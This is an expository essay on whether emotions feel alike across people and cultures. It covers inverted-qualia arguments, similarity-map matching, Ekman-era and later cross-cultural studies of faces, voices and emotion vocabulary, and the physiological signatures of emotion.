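Shared learning, as well as common ancestry, can make two minds alike. Children tend to learn Korean if their parents speak it, and students of the same teacher tend to resemble one another. A constructionist could therefore presume that fear is similar in two people who learned the concept in the same village, but would have less reason to presume this of two peoples who had never met.

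If a machine learns from human writing, its similarities to us also have a common cause, unlike those of a chess program whose rules someone wrote by hand. This is a good reason to expect the machine to write about fear as we do, but a much weaker reason to expect the same mechanism to produce the words, because the machine learned from what frightened people wrote and did not inherit the mechanism that made them afraid.

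## Whether feelings could differ while behaviour stays the same

An emotion inversion is an imagined case in which two minds work alike but one feels, say, anger where the other feels fear. Two sisters could share a language and a fear of dogs, and it still seems possible that what one feels when a dog growls is what the other feels when someone insults her. Philosophers have discussed the same idea about colour for much longer.

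### Locke's violet and marigold

In 1689, John Locke imagined two men whose ideas of colour were swapped, so that a violet looked to one the way a marigold looked to the other, and vice versa. Both men would call violets blue and marigolds yellow, since they had learned the words from the same flowers, and both could sort flowers equally well. Locke concluded that nobody could ever discover the difference. He thought people's ideas of colours were mostly alike and said many reasons could be offered for this view, but he didn't give any.

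He was probably wrong that nobody could discover it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* explains that human colour experience is asymmetrical. Yellow is most vivid when it is light, and blue when it is darker. Someone whose blues and yellows were swapped would therefore say that the most vivid blues are lighter than the most vivid yellows, while the rest of us would say the opposite. People can also distinguish more shades between red and blue than between yellow and green, and dark yellow looks brown, whereas dark blue still looks blue. Careful tests could in principle detect such a person, though the encyclopedia's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* adds that the differences might be extremely subtle.

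The philosophers Sydney Shoemaker and Ned Block reply that the lopsidedness is an accident of human vision. Someone who saw only black, white and grey might have light and dark swapped, and other creatures might have perfectly symmetrical colours. One such possible creature would be enough to refute functionalism, but the reply doesn't help anyone find out whether her neighbour's experiences differ from her own.

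Shoemaker also argued that an undetectable inversion could come about in stages. Suppose a woman wakes up to find that everything blue looks red and everything red looks blue. She notices at once, but over the years she learns to call the sky "blue" again, and then she forgets that it ever looked different. She now behaves like everyone else, and if she can end up in this condition, someone else could presumably be born in it. Daniel Dennett and others have objected that once she calls the sky blue without thinking and nothing seems odd to her, her experience may have gone back to normal.

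People's experiences certainly differ in small ways. In a 1968 experiment on 50 people with normal colour vision, the light that looked pure green, neither bluish nor yellowish, ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres. A light that looked pure green to one person could therefore look bluish to another, and the experimenters could detect this difference from what people told them.

### Could danger feel like an insult?

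Chappell (2008), in *Inverting Emotional Qualia*, suspects that emotions could not be swapped like this, because a judgement is part of what we feel. If the passenger gripping her armrest in turbulence felt anger, part of her experience would be a sense that someone had wronged her. But the rest of her mind is supposed to be just like any frightened passenger's, and she thinks only that the plane may crash. Chappell doubts that it makes sense to remove the judgement and swap whatever feeling is left, and compares this to removing the redness from scarlet and asking what remains.

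The argument works well for resentment of a colleague, but less well for emotions that aren't about anything in particular. Someone who wakes at four in the morning full of dread may not be judging anything, so it is hard to see what would stop her dread from feeling the way irritability feels to someone else.

Another argument is that the feel of an emotion includes an urge to act. If part of feeling disgust is feeling an urge to get away, nobody could have that feeling and behave as though enchanted. Ballard (2024), in *The Non-Arbitrary Link between Feeling and Value*, disagrees, and describes a creature who looks at a mountain range and feels what we would call revulsion, but judges the mountains beautiful, keeps looking and takes photographs.

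To show that feeling and motivation can separate, Ballard points out that readers pity Anna Karenina with no urge to help her. A chain smoker may reach for his fiftieth cigarette of the day although the thought of it repels him. Regret and fond memory both make us dwell on the past, but only regret hurts. Shame is as unpleasant as regret, yet it makes us avoid the memory.

These cases show that the usual pairing of feeling and motive can occasionally fail. They give much less reason to think that revulsion could accompany every response to beauty throughout a lifetime. The smoker's addiction explains his behaviour, and the reader knows that Anna is fictional. Ballard also finds the inverted creature deeply unnatural, and reacts the same way to creatures with two unpleasant emotions swapped, such as one that feels rage at things it finds foul.

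Campbell (2000), in *Physicalism, Qualia Inversion, And Affective States*, makes a more modest claim. Colours have an emotional component, so swapping someone's colour experiences would also swap some of her emotional reactions. Because emotions are so closely connected with behaviour, the swap would probably show in how she acts. The same reasoning should apply more directly to emotions themselves. Someone who felt contentment where others feel fear would presumably be slow to leave a burning building. It is less clear how behaviour would reveal a swap of fear and anger, which are both unpleasant and highly activated.

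The standard reply is that no description of behaviour logically entails a feeling. A reader commenting on Chappell's post imagines one language that describes only how experiences feel and another that describes only where the atoms are. No interesting statement about how experiences feel follows logically from statements about where the atoms are. So we can say without contradiction that a man who runs from a bear feels what we feel when we are angry.

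There seems to be no contradiction in saying that two beings behave identically but have different feelings. That doesn't show that there could be such beings. There is also no contradiction in saying that gold has an atomic number other than 79, yet gold could not have had any other. Much of the disagreement comes from people having different kinds of possibility in mind.

| Position | What stays the same | Verdict on a swap |
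|---|---|---|
| Chappell | Judgements and patterns of thought, as well as behaviour | Conceptually and metaphysically impossible |
| The commenter | Outward behaviour | Logically possible, meaning that it involves no contradiction |
| Ballard | Motivation and evaluation, though perhaps not every functional property | Possible in a broadly logical sense, but perhaps not in the actual world |
| Campbell | Behaviour | Not worth taking seriously, because the swap would probably show |

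The commenter and any one of the others could both be right. A functionalist can also accept the commenter's claim, since two minds may behave alike while working differently inside.

Chalmers (1995) argues in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that the link between brains and experiences is at least a law of nature, whether or not it is logically necessary. His thought experiment is about colours, but it also applies to fear. Suppose surgeons give a frightened woman a silicon circuit that does exactly what one part of her brain does, with a switch between the two. If the circuit produced the feeling of anger, flicking the switch back and forth would make her feelings alternate between fear and anger, while she went on thinking and saying that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds this too strange to believe. The argument covers only minds with the same detailed organisation. No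 two people's brains match that closely, so it leaves open whether the two sisters' fears feel alike.

### Pain that patients do not mind

If a feeling has parts that can separate, it is easier to imagine recombining them. The best-known evidence comes from pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage in which people seem to recognise pain without minding it. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described the condition in 1928, and *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of reported cases at about 30. When Schilder and Stengel pricked one of their patients, she said "that hurts", smiled, and held her hand out further towards the examiner.

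Griffith and Kind (2023), in *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain*, describe tests that the neurologist Marcelo Berthier and his colleagues ran on six patients in 1988. The tests included pinpricks, heat, squeezed tendons and mock punches. The patients hardly flinched, none got angry with the examiners, and some laughed. Three of the patients received electric shocks of increasing strength. They first called the shocks painful at 5.1 milliamps on average, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people, a difference Berthier's team did not consider significant. But the gap between the first painful shock and the first intolerable one was over 600 percent greater for the patients than for the healthy people.

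Many philosophers conclude that these patients feel pain without its unpleasantness. Griffith and Kind think the evidence is too weak to support this conclusion. Many of the patients had trouble understanding language, and in a later series of ten, five recovered from asymbolia as their language recovered. Two others remembered the examiners inflicting the pain but said they had not felt it. Klein (2015), in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, proposes instead that the patients have stopped caring about their bodies in general, in which case the pain itself may be normal. It is also unsettled which brain damage causes asymbolia. According to *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, nobody has replicated the finding that damage to the insula, a region folded inside the cortex, causes it.

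Even on the usual interpretation, asymbolia gives little support to emotion inversion. It suggests that the sensation of pain can occur without the distress, which counts against treating every feeling as indivisible. But patients who lose the distress also stop flinching and protecting themselves, so their behaviour changes too, as Campbell would expect.

### Matching feelings without their names

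The sisters cannot compare their feelings directly, but each can say how similar her own feelings are to one another. One sister might find fear much closer to anger than to boredom. If we collect enough of these judgements, we can turn them into distances and draw a map of each sister's emotions. We then remove the names from both maps and look for the pairing that best preserves the distances. For a pairing *p*, we add up the errors over every pair of emotions *i* and *j*:

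error(*p*) = Σ [*d*₁(*i*, *j*) − *d*₂(*p*(*i*), *p*(*j*))]²

Here *d*₁ is a distance on the first sister's map and *d*₂ is a distance on the second's. Once we have found the pairing with the smallest error, we restore the emotion names and check whether one sister's fear is paired with the other's.

Suppose the map has two axes, valence and arousal, and we begin with just joy, contentment, boredom and fear, at the corners of a square. Neighbouring corners are 2 apart and opposite corners about 2.83. There are 24 ways to pair one sister's four emotions with the other's, and eight of them preserve every distance, because a square looks the same after four rotations (counting the one that leaves it alone) and four reflections. One of the reflections exchanges joy with fear and contentment with boredom. If one sister's feelings had changed places in this way, she would give exactly the same similarity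 judgements as the other, so this test would miss it. (Her behaviour might still give her away, if pleasant feelings attract people and unpleasant ones repel them.)

Now add anger, with the same arousal as fear but slightly less unpleasant:

| Emotion | Valence | Arousal | Distance from anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Contentment | 1 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Boredom | −1 | −1 | 2.06 |
| Fear | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
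| Anger | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Of the 120 possible pairings, only the true one now preserves every distance. Fear and anger are the only two emotions 0.5 apart, and joy and anger are the only two 1.5 apart. Anger is the only emotion in both pairs, so it must be matched with anger, and its distances to the other four emotions then determine their matches. If we had put anger on the diagonal between fear and contentment, it would have been equally far from joy and boredom, and those two could still have been swapped.

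This test could detect the inversion we started with. If one sister felt anger at growling dogs and fear at insults, and judged by how the emotions felt, she would place what she calls "fear" at a distance of 1.5 from joy. The search would then pair her "fear" with her sister's "anger". But real judgements are noisy, and this swap, which philosophers often imagine, is one of the harder ones to detect. In this example, wrongly exchanging fear and anger produces an error of only 0.72, against 4.75 for exchanging fear and joy.

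### From colours to emotions

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to colour in *Is my "red" your "red"?*. They asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of them probably with red-green deficiencies, to judge online how similar 93 colours are to one another. There are more than 10¹⁴⁴ ways to pair two sets of 93 colours, too many to check, so they used a method called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. It allows a colour to match several others with different probabilities and improves the match step by step from many starting points.

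Each person had judged at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, so the researchers pooled the answers of 128 people at a time and compared one group with another, in 20 random draws. For two groups with typical colour vision, the search matched 51 percent of colours to the same colour, compared with 1.1 percent by chance. The right colour was among the five most likely matches 94 percent of the time. Two colour-blind groups matched each other about as well, at 57 percent. Between a typical group and a colour-blind one, only 3.8 percent of colours matched, probably because reds and greens are close together on the colour-blind map. The two maps would have looked fairly similar if the researchers had assumed from the start that red corresponds to red, with a correlation of 0.66 in one such comparison.

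Colour names are unlikely to explain all of this agreement. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) reports that children and adults have similar maps of colour, even though children's understanding and use of colour names change a great deal as they grow up.

Two groups can match closely even if the people within them differ a great deal. If one person in ten had inverted colours, random groups of 128 would contain similar numbers of such people, and the pooled maps would still agree. Masafumi Oizumi, who helped to lead the study, acknowledges in the University of Tokyo's *Is my red your red?* (2025) that it could not show anything about individual differences.

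Even a perfect match between two individuals' maps would not prove that they have the same experiences. The philosopher Keith Allen argues in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* that someone who sees red differently from you might see every other colour differently too, with the relations between the colours unchanged. A tune similarly keeps its intervals in another key. Kawakita and colleagues agree that matching maps are necessary for having the same experiences but not sufficient. They note that large language models also produce colour similarities that align with those of people with typical vision, but they do not conclude that the models see anything.

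*Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study so far for emotion. The researchers used existing ratings of 550 short videos on 80 emotions, with four people rating each emotion. They split the four at random into two pairs and treated each half of the data as if it came from one viewer. Within each half, they measured how similar the videos were in the emotions they produced, then tried to match the videos across halves without labels.

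The search matched 16.4 percent of the videos to themselves, compared with about 1 percent for shuffled data. When the researchers sorted the videos into ten clusters by the emotions they produced, 66 percent landed in the right cluster, compared with 17 to 19 percent for shuffled data. So the two halves agreed well on a video's broad group, but much less well on its exact place. The agreement on broad groups is reasonable evidence that people share a rough sense of which situations feel alike.

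The result is much weaker evidence that each person's fear matches everyone else's. The items on the map were videos rather than emotions, and each artificial viewer combined ratings from many people, so no individual had a complete map. The method also cannot detect whether one half used "fear" and "anger" the other way round, because swapping those two columns of ratings throughout one half would leave every distance between videos the same.

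A better test would ask each person to judge how similar her own emotions feel to one another. Twenty emotions make only 190 pairs, which one person could judge in an afternoon. It would be hard to get her to compare the feelings rather than what she knows about the words, but asking just after something has frightened or annoyed her might help. If the best match between people's judgements regularly paired some people's fear with other people's anger, or if two populations matched as badly as the typical and colour-blind groups did, that would be good evidence against a common mapping of feelings.

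## Faces, voices and words across cultures

Most cross-cultural studies of emotion test whether people in different societies see the same emotion in the same face, as the program view predicts. Most don't compare people's feelings directly, which is harder to do.

### Ekman and Friesen among the Fore

The most famous tests took place among the Fore, a people of the New Guinea highlands. In a 1969 study by Ekman and two colleagues, people chose one of six emotion words for each photograph of a face. According to the scores reproduced in Penn State's textbook, 88 percent of the American participants called the fearful face afraid, but only about half of the Fore did. Among the Fore who answered in their own language, 56 percent called the sad face angry.

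People who cannot read a list of six words have trouble keeping it in mind, so Ekman and Friesen switched to stories for their 1971 study. Each of 189 adults listened to a story, looked at three photographs of Westerners and picked the face that matched the story. Most of the stories were one sentence long, such as the sadness story, in which someone's child had died. In the longer fear story, a person is alone in a house in an empty village, with no knife, axe or bow, and a wild pig stands in the doorway and won't leave.

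Someone who guessed would be right a third of the time. The adults chose the expected face 86 to 100 percent of the time for happiness, 82 to 87 percent for anger, 69 to 87 percent for sadness, 77 to 89 percent for disgust and 65 to 71 percent for surprise. For fear, the score depended heavily on the other two faces:

| Other two faces | Number of adults | Chose the fearful face |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness, disgust | 31 | 87% |
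| Anger, happiness | 35 | 86% |
| Disgust, happiness | 26 | 85% |
| Anger, disgust | 92 | 64% |
| Surprise, disgust | 31 | 52% |
| Surprise, happiness | 65 | 48% |
| Surprise, sadness | 57 | 28% |

In the last of these groups, 67 percent thought the surprised face belonged to the person facing the pig. Ekman and Friesen also tested 130 children, who mostly scored higher than the adults. But the children chose between only two photographs, and the pair shown after the fear story never included a surprised face.

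Like the Fore, Japanese participants have confused fear and surprise. Penn State's *Fear, Anxiety, and Stress* describes a 1989 study by David Matsumoto and Ekman in which 31 percent of Japanese participants called the fearful faces afraid and 50 percent called them surprised. Matsumoto and Ekman dropped fear from the rest of the study.

### How a short list raises agreement

When people match a scowl to the word "angry" more often than chance, this need not mean that they have recognised anger. One reason, given by Crivelli, Jarillo and colleagues in *Reading Emotions From Faces in Two Indigenous Societies*, is that they may be able to eliminate some of the other words without recognising the emotion. Suppose a woman can see only whether a face looks pleasant or unpleasant, and activated or calm. Shown a scowl and the words "happy", "surprised", "afraid", "angry", "disgusted" and "sad",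 she can rule out three of them. Guessing among the rest, she will be right a third of the time, twice as often as if she guessed among all six.

The same woman would have got a perfect score on the Ekman and Friesen happiness trials in which the other two faces showed disgust and anger, as all 36 Fore adults in that group did. She would have done much worse on the fear trials with anger and disgust, because all three faces are unpleasant and activated. The Fore scored 64 percent on these, well above the third expected from guessing, so they were probably using more than pleasantness and arousal. But they may have chosen the fear face because wide eyes also suit someone who is watching a pig, without recognising fear.

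People can also use a list to work by elimination, giving a puzzling face whichever word they have not used yet. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues, 2020) cites experiments in which choosing from a list made even contrived vocal sounds and unfamiliar emotion categories look universal.

The obvious remedy is free labelling, in which people describe the face in their own words. Darwin tried this with his informants, and their answers varied widely. Ekman replies that Carroll Izard found agreement across cultures for most emotions even when people chose their own words. But Izard's participants came from literate societies, where they could have learned these expressions from the same films and books.

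Free labelling has its own problem, because someone has to decide which answers count. If a person looks at a pouting face and says "crying", the researcher must decide whether she has recognised sadness. Free sorting, in which people put photographs into piles, avoids this problem at first, but it returns when the researcher asks what the piles mean.

Some researchers avoid words by measuring where people look. *Attentional Bias to Facial Expressions of Different Emotions* compared young people in Germany and among the Hai||om of southern Africa. In both groups, fearful faces attracted attention but angry faces did not. However, a face can draw a viewer's eyes without the viewer knowing what it expresses.

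### The Himba and the Hadza

Before 2008, only three papers had reported formal experiments on these expressions in small-scale societies. Gendron and colleagues count eleven more published between then and their own paper, and four of those eleven fit the universality hypothesis.

In *Perceptions of emotion from facial expressions are not culturally universal*, Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014) asked the Himba, who herd and farm in Namibia, to sort 36 photographs of six African Americans posing happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and a neutral face. One group sorted the photographs freely, while another first heard the six categories, according to Popular Science's *Facial Expressions Aren’t As Universal As Scientists Have Thought*.

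Without the words, Americans sorted the faces into roughly the expected piles. The Himba did not, though they did put smiling faces together and wide-eyed faces together. With the words, both groups came closer to the expected pattern, but clear differences remained.

Constructionists conclude that the words supplied the concepts. A defender of affect programs could say that the words only told people which similarities to sort by, as someone sorting books needs to know whether to sort by author or subject. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the Americans needed so much less guidance.

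The Hadza, who hunt and gather in northern Tanzania, are a particularly good test because basic-emotion theorists think these expressions evolved among hunter-gatherers. (They are a modern people, of course, and some have been to school.) Gendron and colleagues asked 43 Hadza adults and 45 Americans what the person in each of six photographs was feeling. The table gives the share who used the expected word or a synonym:

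| Face | Expected word | Hadza | Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scowl | Anger | 67% | 69% |
| Smile | Happiness | 44% | 78% |
| Wide eyes | Surprise | 15% | 76% |
| Pout | Sadness | 12% | 76% |
| Wide-eyed gasp | Fear | 7% | 67% |
| Wrinkled nose | Disgust | 0% | 69% |

The averages are 24 percent for the Hadza and 73 percent for the Americans. The two groups are almost equal on the scowl, which seems to support Ekman, but the Hadza also used their word for anger for 26 percent of pouts and 21 percent of gasps. They have few such words to choose from, as a dictionary of their language has only 21 clear terms for mental states.

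The low scores partly reflect what the Hadza chose to talk about. Many described actions, such as the 42 percent who said the pouting person was crying and the 58 percent who said the smiling person was laughing or smiling. Counting "crying" as sadness would make their score on the pout much higher. But 17 percent also said the person with the wrinkled nose was crying, and no similar allowance would fix the low scores for fear or disgust.

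In a second study, Hadza and American adults heard a story and chose which of two faces matched it. When one face was pleasant and the other unpleasant, the Hadza were right 77 to 80 percent of the time. When the faces were alike in both pleasantness and arousal, the Hadza were right 64 percent of the time and the Americans 87 percent.

With two faces to choose from, a guesser scores 50 percent. The usual correction for guessing among *k* options is:

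corrected score = (score − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

This lowers the Hadza's score from 64 to 28 percent and the Americans' from 87 to 74 percent, which are close to the averages for free labelling. Much of the apparent conflict between the two methods disappears once we allow for guessing and for pleasantness.

The results for particular emotions still conflict. The Hadza chose the gasping face for fear 72 percent of the time, though only 7 percent had called it fear in their own words. The pattern was reversed for anger, with the Hadza choosing the scowl only 61 percent of the time. If they consistently linked each face to one emotion, the two methods should have agreed more closely.

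### The Trobrianders' threatening gasp

Crivelli, Jarillo and colleagues ruled out elimination by asking each participant about just one emotion. Young people in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea looked at six photographs and touched, say, the angry face. Both of the researchers who did the fieldwork had learned the local language, so they needed no interpreter. (A member of Ekman's expedition later warned that interpreters there might have steered people towards the expected answers.)

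The 68 Trobrianders chose the expected face 32 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for 113 Spanish children. When asked for the angry face, the Trobrianders touched the scowl in only 7 percent of trials and the gasping face in 30 percent. In another study, of 36 young people on an island in Mozambique, the match rate was 56 percent for happiness and between 22 and 53 percent for the other emotions.

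Crivelli, Russell and colleagues followed this up in *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society* (2016). Of 36 Trobriand adolescents, who could choose the same face more than once, 56 percent picked the gasping face for anger and 39 percent for fear. The researchers then asked 58 other Trobrianders and 58 Spaniards which of four faces belonged to someone about to attack. Of the Trobrianders, 78 percent chose the gasping face, while the Spaniards most often chose the scowl, at 47 percent. Crivelli and colleagues point out that Māori dancers make a similar face, with the tongue out, to frighten an audience.

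Sauter objects that these findings may be inconsistent with one another (reported in Suttie, 2017). In the earlier study, the Trobrianders chose the gasping face about equally often for fear, anger and disgust. The objection has some force, because only about 13 people answered for each emotion in that study. But participants rarely chose the scowl for anger in either study (7 percent, then 6 percent), and I put more weight on that result than on the exact meaning of the gasp.

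A society could have the same emotions as ours but use a different face to threaten, so Trobrianders may feel fear and anger even if all of them read the gasping face as a threat. They have words for both emotions, *kokola* (fear) and *leya* (anger).

All of this research used Western poses. *Cultural facial expressions dynamically convey emotion category and intensity information* (Chen, Messinger and colleagues, 2024) instead used computer-animated faces showing random combinations drawn from 41 facial movements. Sixty East Asians and 60 Western Europeans each judged 2,400 of these faces, choosing one of six emotions or "other". From these choices, the researchers worked out which movements each group expected for each emotion. A statistical classifier trained on one culture's expectations correctly identified the other's happiness, surprise and sadness, but did worse on anger, disgust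 and fear.

### What voices add

In 2010, Sauter and three colleagues, including Ekman, tested whether people recognize emotions in voices from another culture. Himba and English listeners heard a short story, such as one about someone whose relative had died, and then two wordless sounds. They chose the sound that the person in the story would make. Each group did better than chance with the other's sounds of anger, disgust, fear, sadness, surprise and amusement. Listeners did less well with the other culture's sounds of relief, achievement and physical pleasure.

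Gendron and Barrett's team later played Himba listeners nine kinds of sound, including giggles, growls, screams and sighs, and let them answer in their own words. *Hearing emotion in voices*, in *How Emotions Are Made*, reports that the listeners showed high agreement only on amusement, at around 80 percent, about the same as Americans. The Himba again tended to name behaviour where Americans named feelings.

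The two teams also disagree about the earlier experiment. Sauter's team made sure that listeners could explain the emotion in a story before they heard the sounds. Barrett's team thinks this may have taught them the concept being tested. I find Sauter's check reasonable, because we can't tell whether listeners match a scream with fear if they have misunderstood the story. Even if the check taught them something about fear, it would not have taught them how frightened people from another culture sound.

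In 2015 Sauter's team reanalysed the data and found that listeners picked the right sound more often than chance, even when the wrong sound was just as unpleasant. But the reanalysis did not control for arousal, and listeners may match a scream to a frightening story partly because both are intense.

The theory that expressions have dialects predicts some variation, because it holds that groups living apart slowly develop their own ways of making the same signals. *Vocal communication across cultures* adds that this variation must have a limit, as frowns will probably never serve the purpose that smiles do. It also notes that almost nobody has closely examined how the sounds themselves differ between cultures.

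### Making a face

Most of the evidence so far concerns how people interpret expressions. Two peoples could make the same faces but interpret them differently, or agree on what posed faces mean but rarely make those faces themselves.

Ekman also studied the faces the Fore made. Paul Ekman Group's *Universal Facial Expressions* shows a man posing the face he would make if friends had come, if his child had just died, or if he was about to fight. When American students judged such films, they identified happiness 73 percent of the time but fear only 18 percent, about what they would have scored by guessing. Americans therefore found fear on Fore faces as hard to recognize as the Fore found fear on American faces when a surprised face was among the choices.

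*Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies of how people in different cultures make expressions. It concludes that spontaneous expressions are largely shared, while posed ones vary more. In one study, students from five countries posed 22 emotions. Their expressions shared core patterns of movement, but the researchers counted 104 cultural "accents", such as an open-mouthed pucker for positive emotions in India.

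The best example of spontaneous expression comes from the 2004 Olympics, where 84 athletes made similar faces at the moment they won or lost, wherever they came from. Within a few seconds, those from more collectivist countries were masking their expressions more, as Ekman's theory of display rules predicts.

A related study found that blind athletes also displayed pride. This is good evidence, at least in the case of athletes blind from birth, that people don't learn the whole display by watching others.

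The evidence from infants is less favourable to Ekman. Researchers gently held down the arms of 11-month-old American, Japanese and Chinese babies, which should make them angry, and showed them a growling toy gorilla, which should frighten them. The babies' expressions were much alike across the three cultures, but the researchers found no clear match between each emotion and a particular expression. Similarity across cultures therefore does not show that an expression is specific to one emotion.

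Hardly any of the 21 studies involved a small-scale society. Even if Japanese and American judo players make the same face after a defeat, we can't conclude that a Hadza hunter would.

### When is a scowl evidence of anger?

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett, Adolphs and three other researchers reviewed the evidence on what faces reveal about emotion. They concluded that people scowl when angry, smile when happy and so on more often than chance would predict. But people also express each emotion in many other ways, and a scowl often means something other than anger.

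The review distinguishes two tests that a good sign of anger must pass: reliability, which is how often people scowl when they are angry, and specificity, which is how rarely they scowl when they are not. In an interview about the review, Barrett said that people scowl less than 30 percent of the time when they are angry.

Suppose we observe a man at 1,000 moments and he is angry at 50 of them. He scowls at 30 percent of his angry moments. He also scowls at 8 percent of the others, because he is concentrating, say, or the sun is in his eyes. (All of these numbers are invented except the 30 percent, which is Barrett's upper limit.)

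| | Scowling | Not scowling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Not angry | 76 | 874 | 950 |
| Total | 91 | 909 | 1,000 |

If scowling had nothing to do with anger, we would expect about five scowls in his 50 angry moments, so 15 is far above chance. But only 15 of his 91 scowls happened when he was angry, so someone who concluded that he was angry each time he scowled would be wrong about five times out of six. They would also miss 35 of the 50 times he was angry.

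His wife may do much better because she knows the situation. During a quarrel in which he is angry half the time, the same rates would mean that he is angry 79 percent of the times he scowls. People can therefore be good at judging one another's emotions even if the face alone is a poor guide.

Low reliability is more of a problem for Ekman than low specificity. He can accept that people also scowl when they aren't angry, such as in bright sunlight. But he claims that all angry expressions share a core that includes lowered brows. If most angry people don't scowl, then either they are masking their anger or the claim is wrong. Masking is plausible in an office, but less so when someone is alone.

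### Expressions in millions of videos

In a 2021 *Nature* study, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues analysed about six million online videos from 144 countries. They trained one computer system to recognise 16 facial expressions, including awe, contentment and triumph, and used others to identify what was happening in each video. They then measured how often each expression occurred with each kind of event, such as a wedding or a fireworks display.

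About 70 percent of the pattern of associations was the same across 12 regions of the world. Anwar (2021) wrote in *Are Facial Expressions the Same Around the World?* that the findings "confirm the universality of human emotional expression". That goes too far, partly because the system learned from English speakers in India, who labelled video clips with English emotion words. Barrett objected in *Nature* that the system had therefore learned how the labellers interpret faces, not what the people in the videos felt.

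This is a good objection to calling the expressions "awe" or "triumph", but not to the main finding. If we replaced the 16 names with numbers, expression 3 would still appear at the same kinds of event in different regions. The study is good evidence that people in many countries make similar faces on similar occasions. It can't show that they have the same emotion, and it leaves out societies whose members don't post videos.

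### One word for two emotions

Vocabulary is another way to compare cultures. In Persian, the word *ænduh* can mean either grief or regret. In a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, the word *dard* can mean either grief or anxiety. Linguists call this colexification, and it suggests that speakers treat the two emotions as similar.

In a 2019 study in *Science*, Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues compared 24 emotion concepts across 2,474 languages using colexification, the use of one word for two or more concepts. For each language family, they drew a network in which two concepts had a stronger link when more of the languages used one word for both. They then compared the clusters of closely linked concepts between families.

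The clusters differed considerably. Surprise was close to fear in the Austronesian languages, but close to hope and wanting in the Tai-Kadai languages of Southeast Asia. Many Fore speakers also chose a surprised face for fear, though their language belongs to neither family. Language families spoken near each other had more similar networks, which suggests that people share or borrow their ways of grouping emotions.

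The researchers did find that, across language families, emotions tended to cluster with others of similar pleasantness. Arousal also helped predict the clusters, though less well. The role of pleasantness fits the finding that the Hadza scored much better when the two faces differed in pleasantness. There were exceptions, such as the many Austronesian languages that use one word for both love and pity.

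A shared word is limited evidence of a shared emotion. Russian uses one word for the hand and the arm, but Russians can tell them apart. The study also started with 24 concepts that have English names and used dictionaries that had already matched words in other languages to those concepts. This method could show that a language groups fear with surprise, but it was unlikely to reveal an emotion that English has no word for.

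### What would have refuted each side

Almost every correlation in this evidence is above zero and below one, so both camps can claim to be right, as Byrnes argued. The Hadza's 24 percent and the Trobrianders' 32 percent show that the match between faces and emotions is partial, but they do little to settle how close it is.

The camps also use different standards of success. Ekman has argued that agreement above chance is enough, while Keltner and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed 70 to 90 percent. Only the smile consistently met the higher standard in the early studies of isolated societies.

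The Trobriand results came close to meeting Ekman's own condition for refuting him, which was that about 70 percent of one group see one emotion in a face and about 70 percent of another group see a different one. In the first Trobriand study, 93 percent of the Spaniards chose the gasping face when asked for the fearful one. In the second, 56 percent of the Trobrianders chose it when asked for the angry one. When asked which person would attack, 78 percent chose the gasping face. That would exceed 70 percent, but the question was about what the person would do, and a frightened person may attack.

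People who disagree among themselves could never meet that condition. A fairer test is whether people with little outside contact do better than chance when the faces match in pleasantness and arousal. If they failed on every emotion, that would refute the claim that people everywhere recognise these expressions. Gendron and colleagues ran this test on 27 Hadza who had no schooling and spoke little Swahili. The participants scored 65 percent for fear, which was better than chance. Their scores of 58 percent for anger and 60 percent for disgust were not clearly better than chance.

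The results would have damaged constructionism most if the Himba, without emotion words to guide them, had sorted the photographs into the same six piles as the Americans. They would have damaged it almost as much if the babies in all three cultures had made one face when the researchers held their arms and a different one when shown the gorilla.

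## Signatures in the human body and brain

Ekman expected each basic emotion to have its own pattern of bodily change and brain activity, as well as its own facial expression. Psychologists call such a pattern a signature, or fingerprint. A signature of fear would have to be reliable, recurring from one frightened person to the next, and specific, absent when people are angry or sad. Scowling lacks this reliability and specificity as a sign of anger.

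A signature can vary a little. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, point out that a finger leaves slightly different prints depending on pressure, surface and sweat, but an examiner can still tell whose finger it was. If fear has a signature, someone who saw only the recordings of a frightened person's heart and brain should be able to tell that the person was afraid.

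### Heartbeat, breath and sweat

Siegel and colleagues pooled 202 studies, with 8,443 participants, in which experimenters induced an emotion in the laboratory. The studies measured responses of the autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart, lungs and sweat glands without conscious effort. The table gives the average rise from baseline in standard deviations, so 0.5 is a moderate rise:

| Measure | Anger | Fear | Disgust | Happiness | Sadness |
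|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Sweat responses | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Breathing rate | 1.47 | 0.91 | too few studies | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.66 | 0.57 | too few studies | 0.37 | 0.45 |

Sweating hardly distinguishes the emotions. Breathing speeds up most in anger, but that finding comes from only five groups of people, and breathing also speeds up a good deal in fear. Disgust is unusual in leaving the heart rate almost unchanged, but a steady heart rate doesn't indicate disgust, because most people's heart rates are steady most of the time.

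The averages also hide large differences between studies of the same emotion. Real differences between studies, rather than chance, accounted for about 65 percent of the variation in heart-rate results for anger and 83 percent for fear. The method of inducing the emotion, such as a film or an imagined scene, explained little of these differences.

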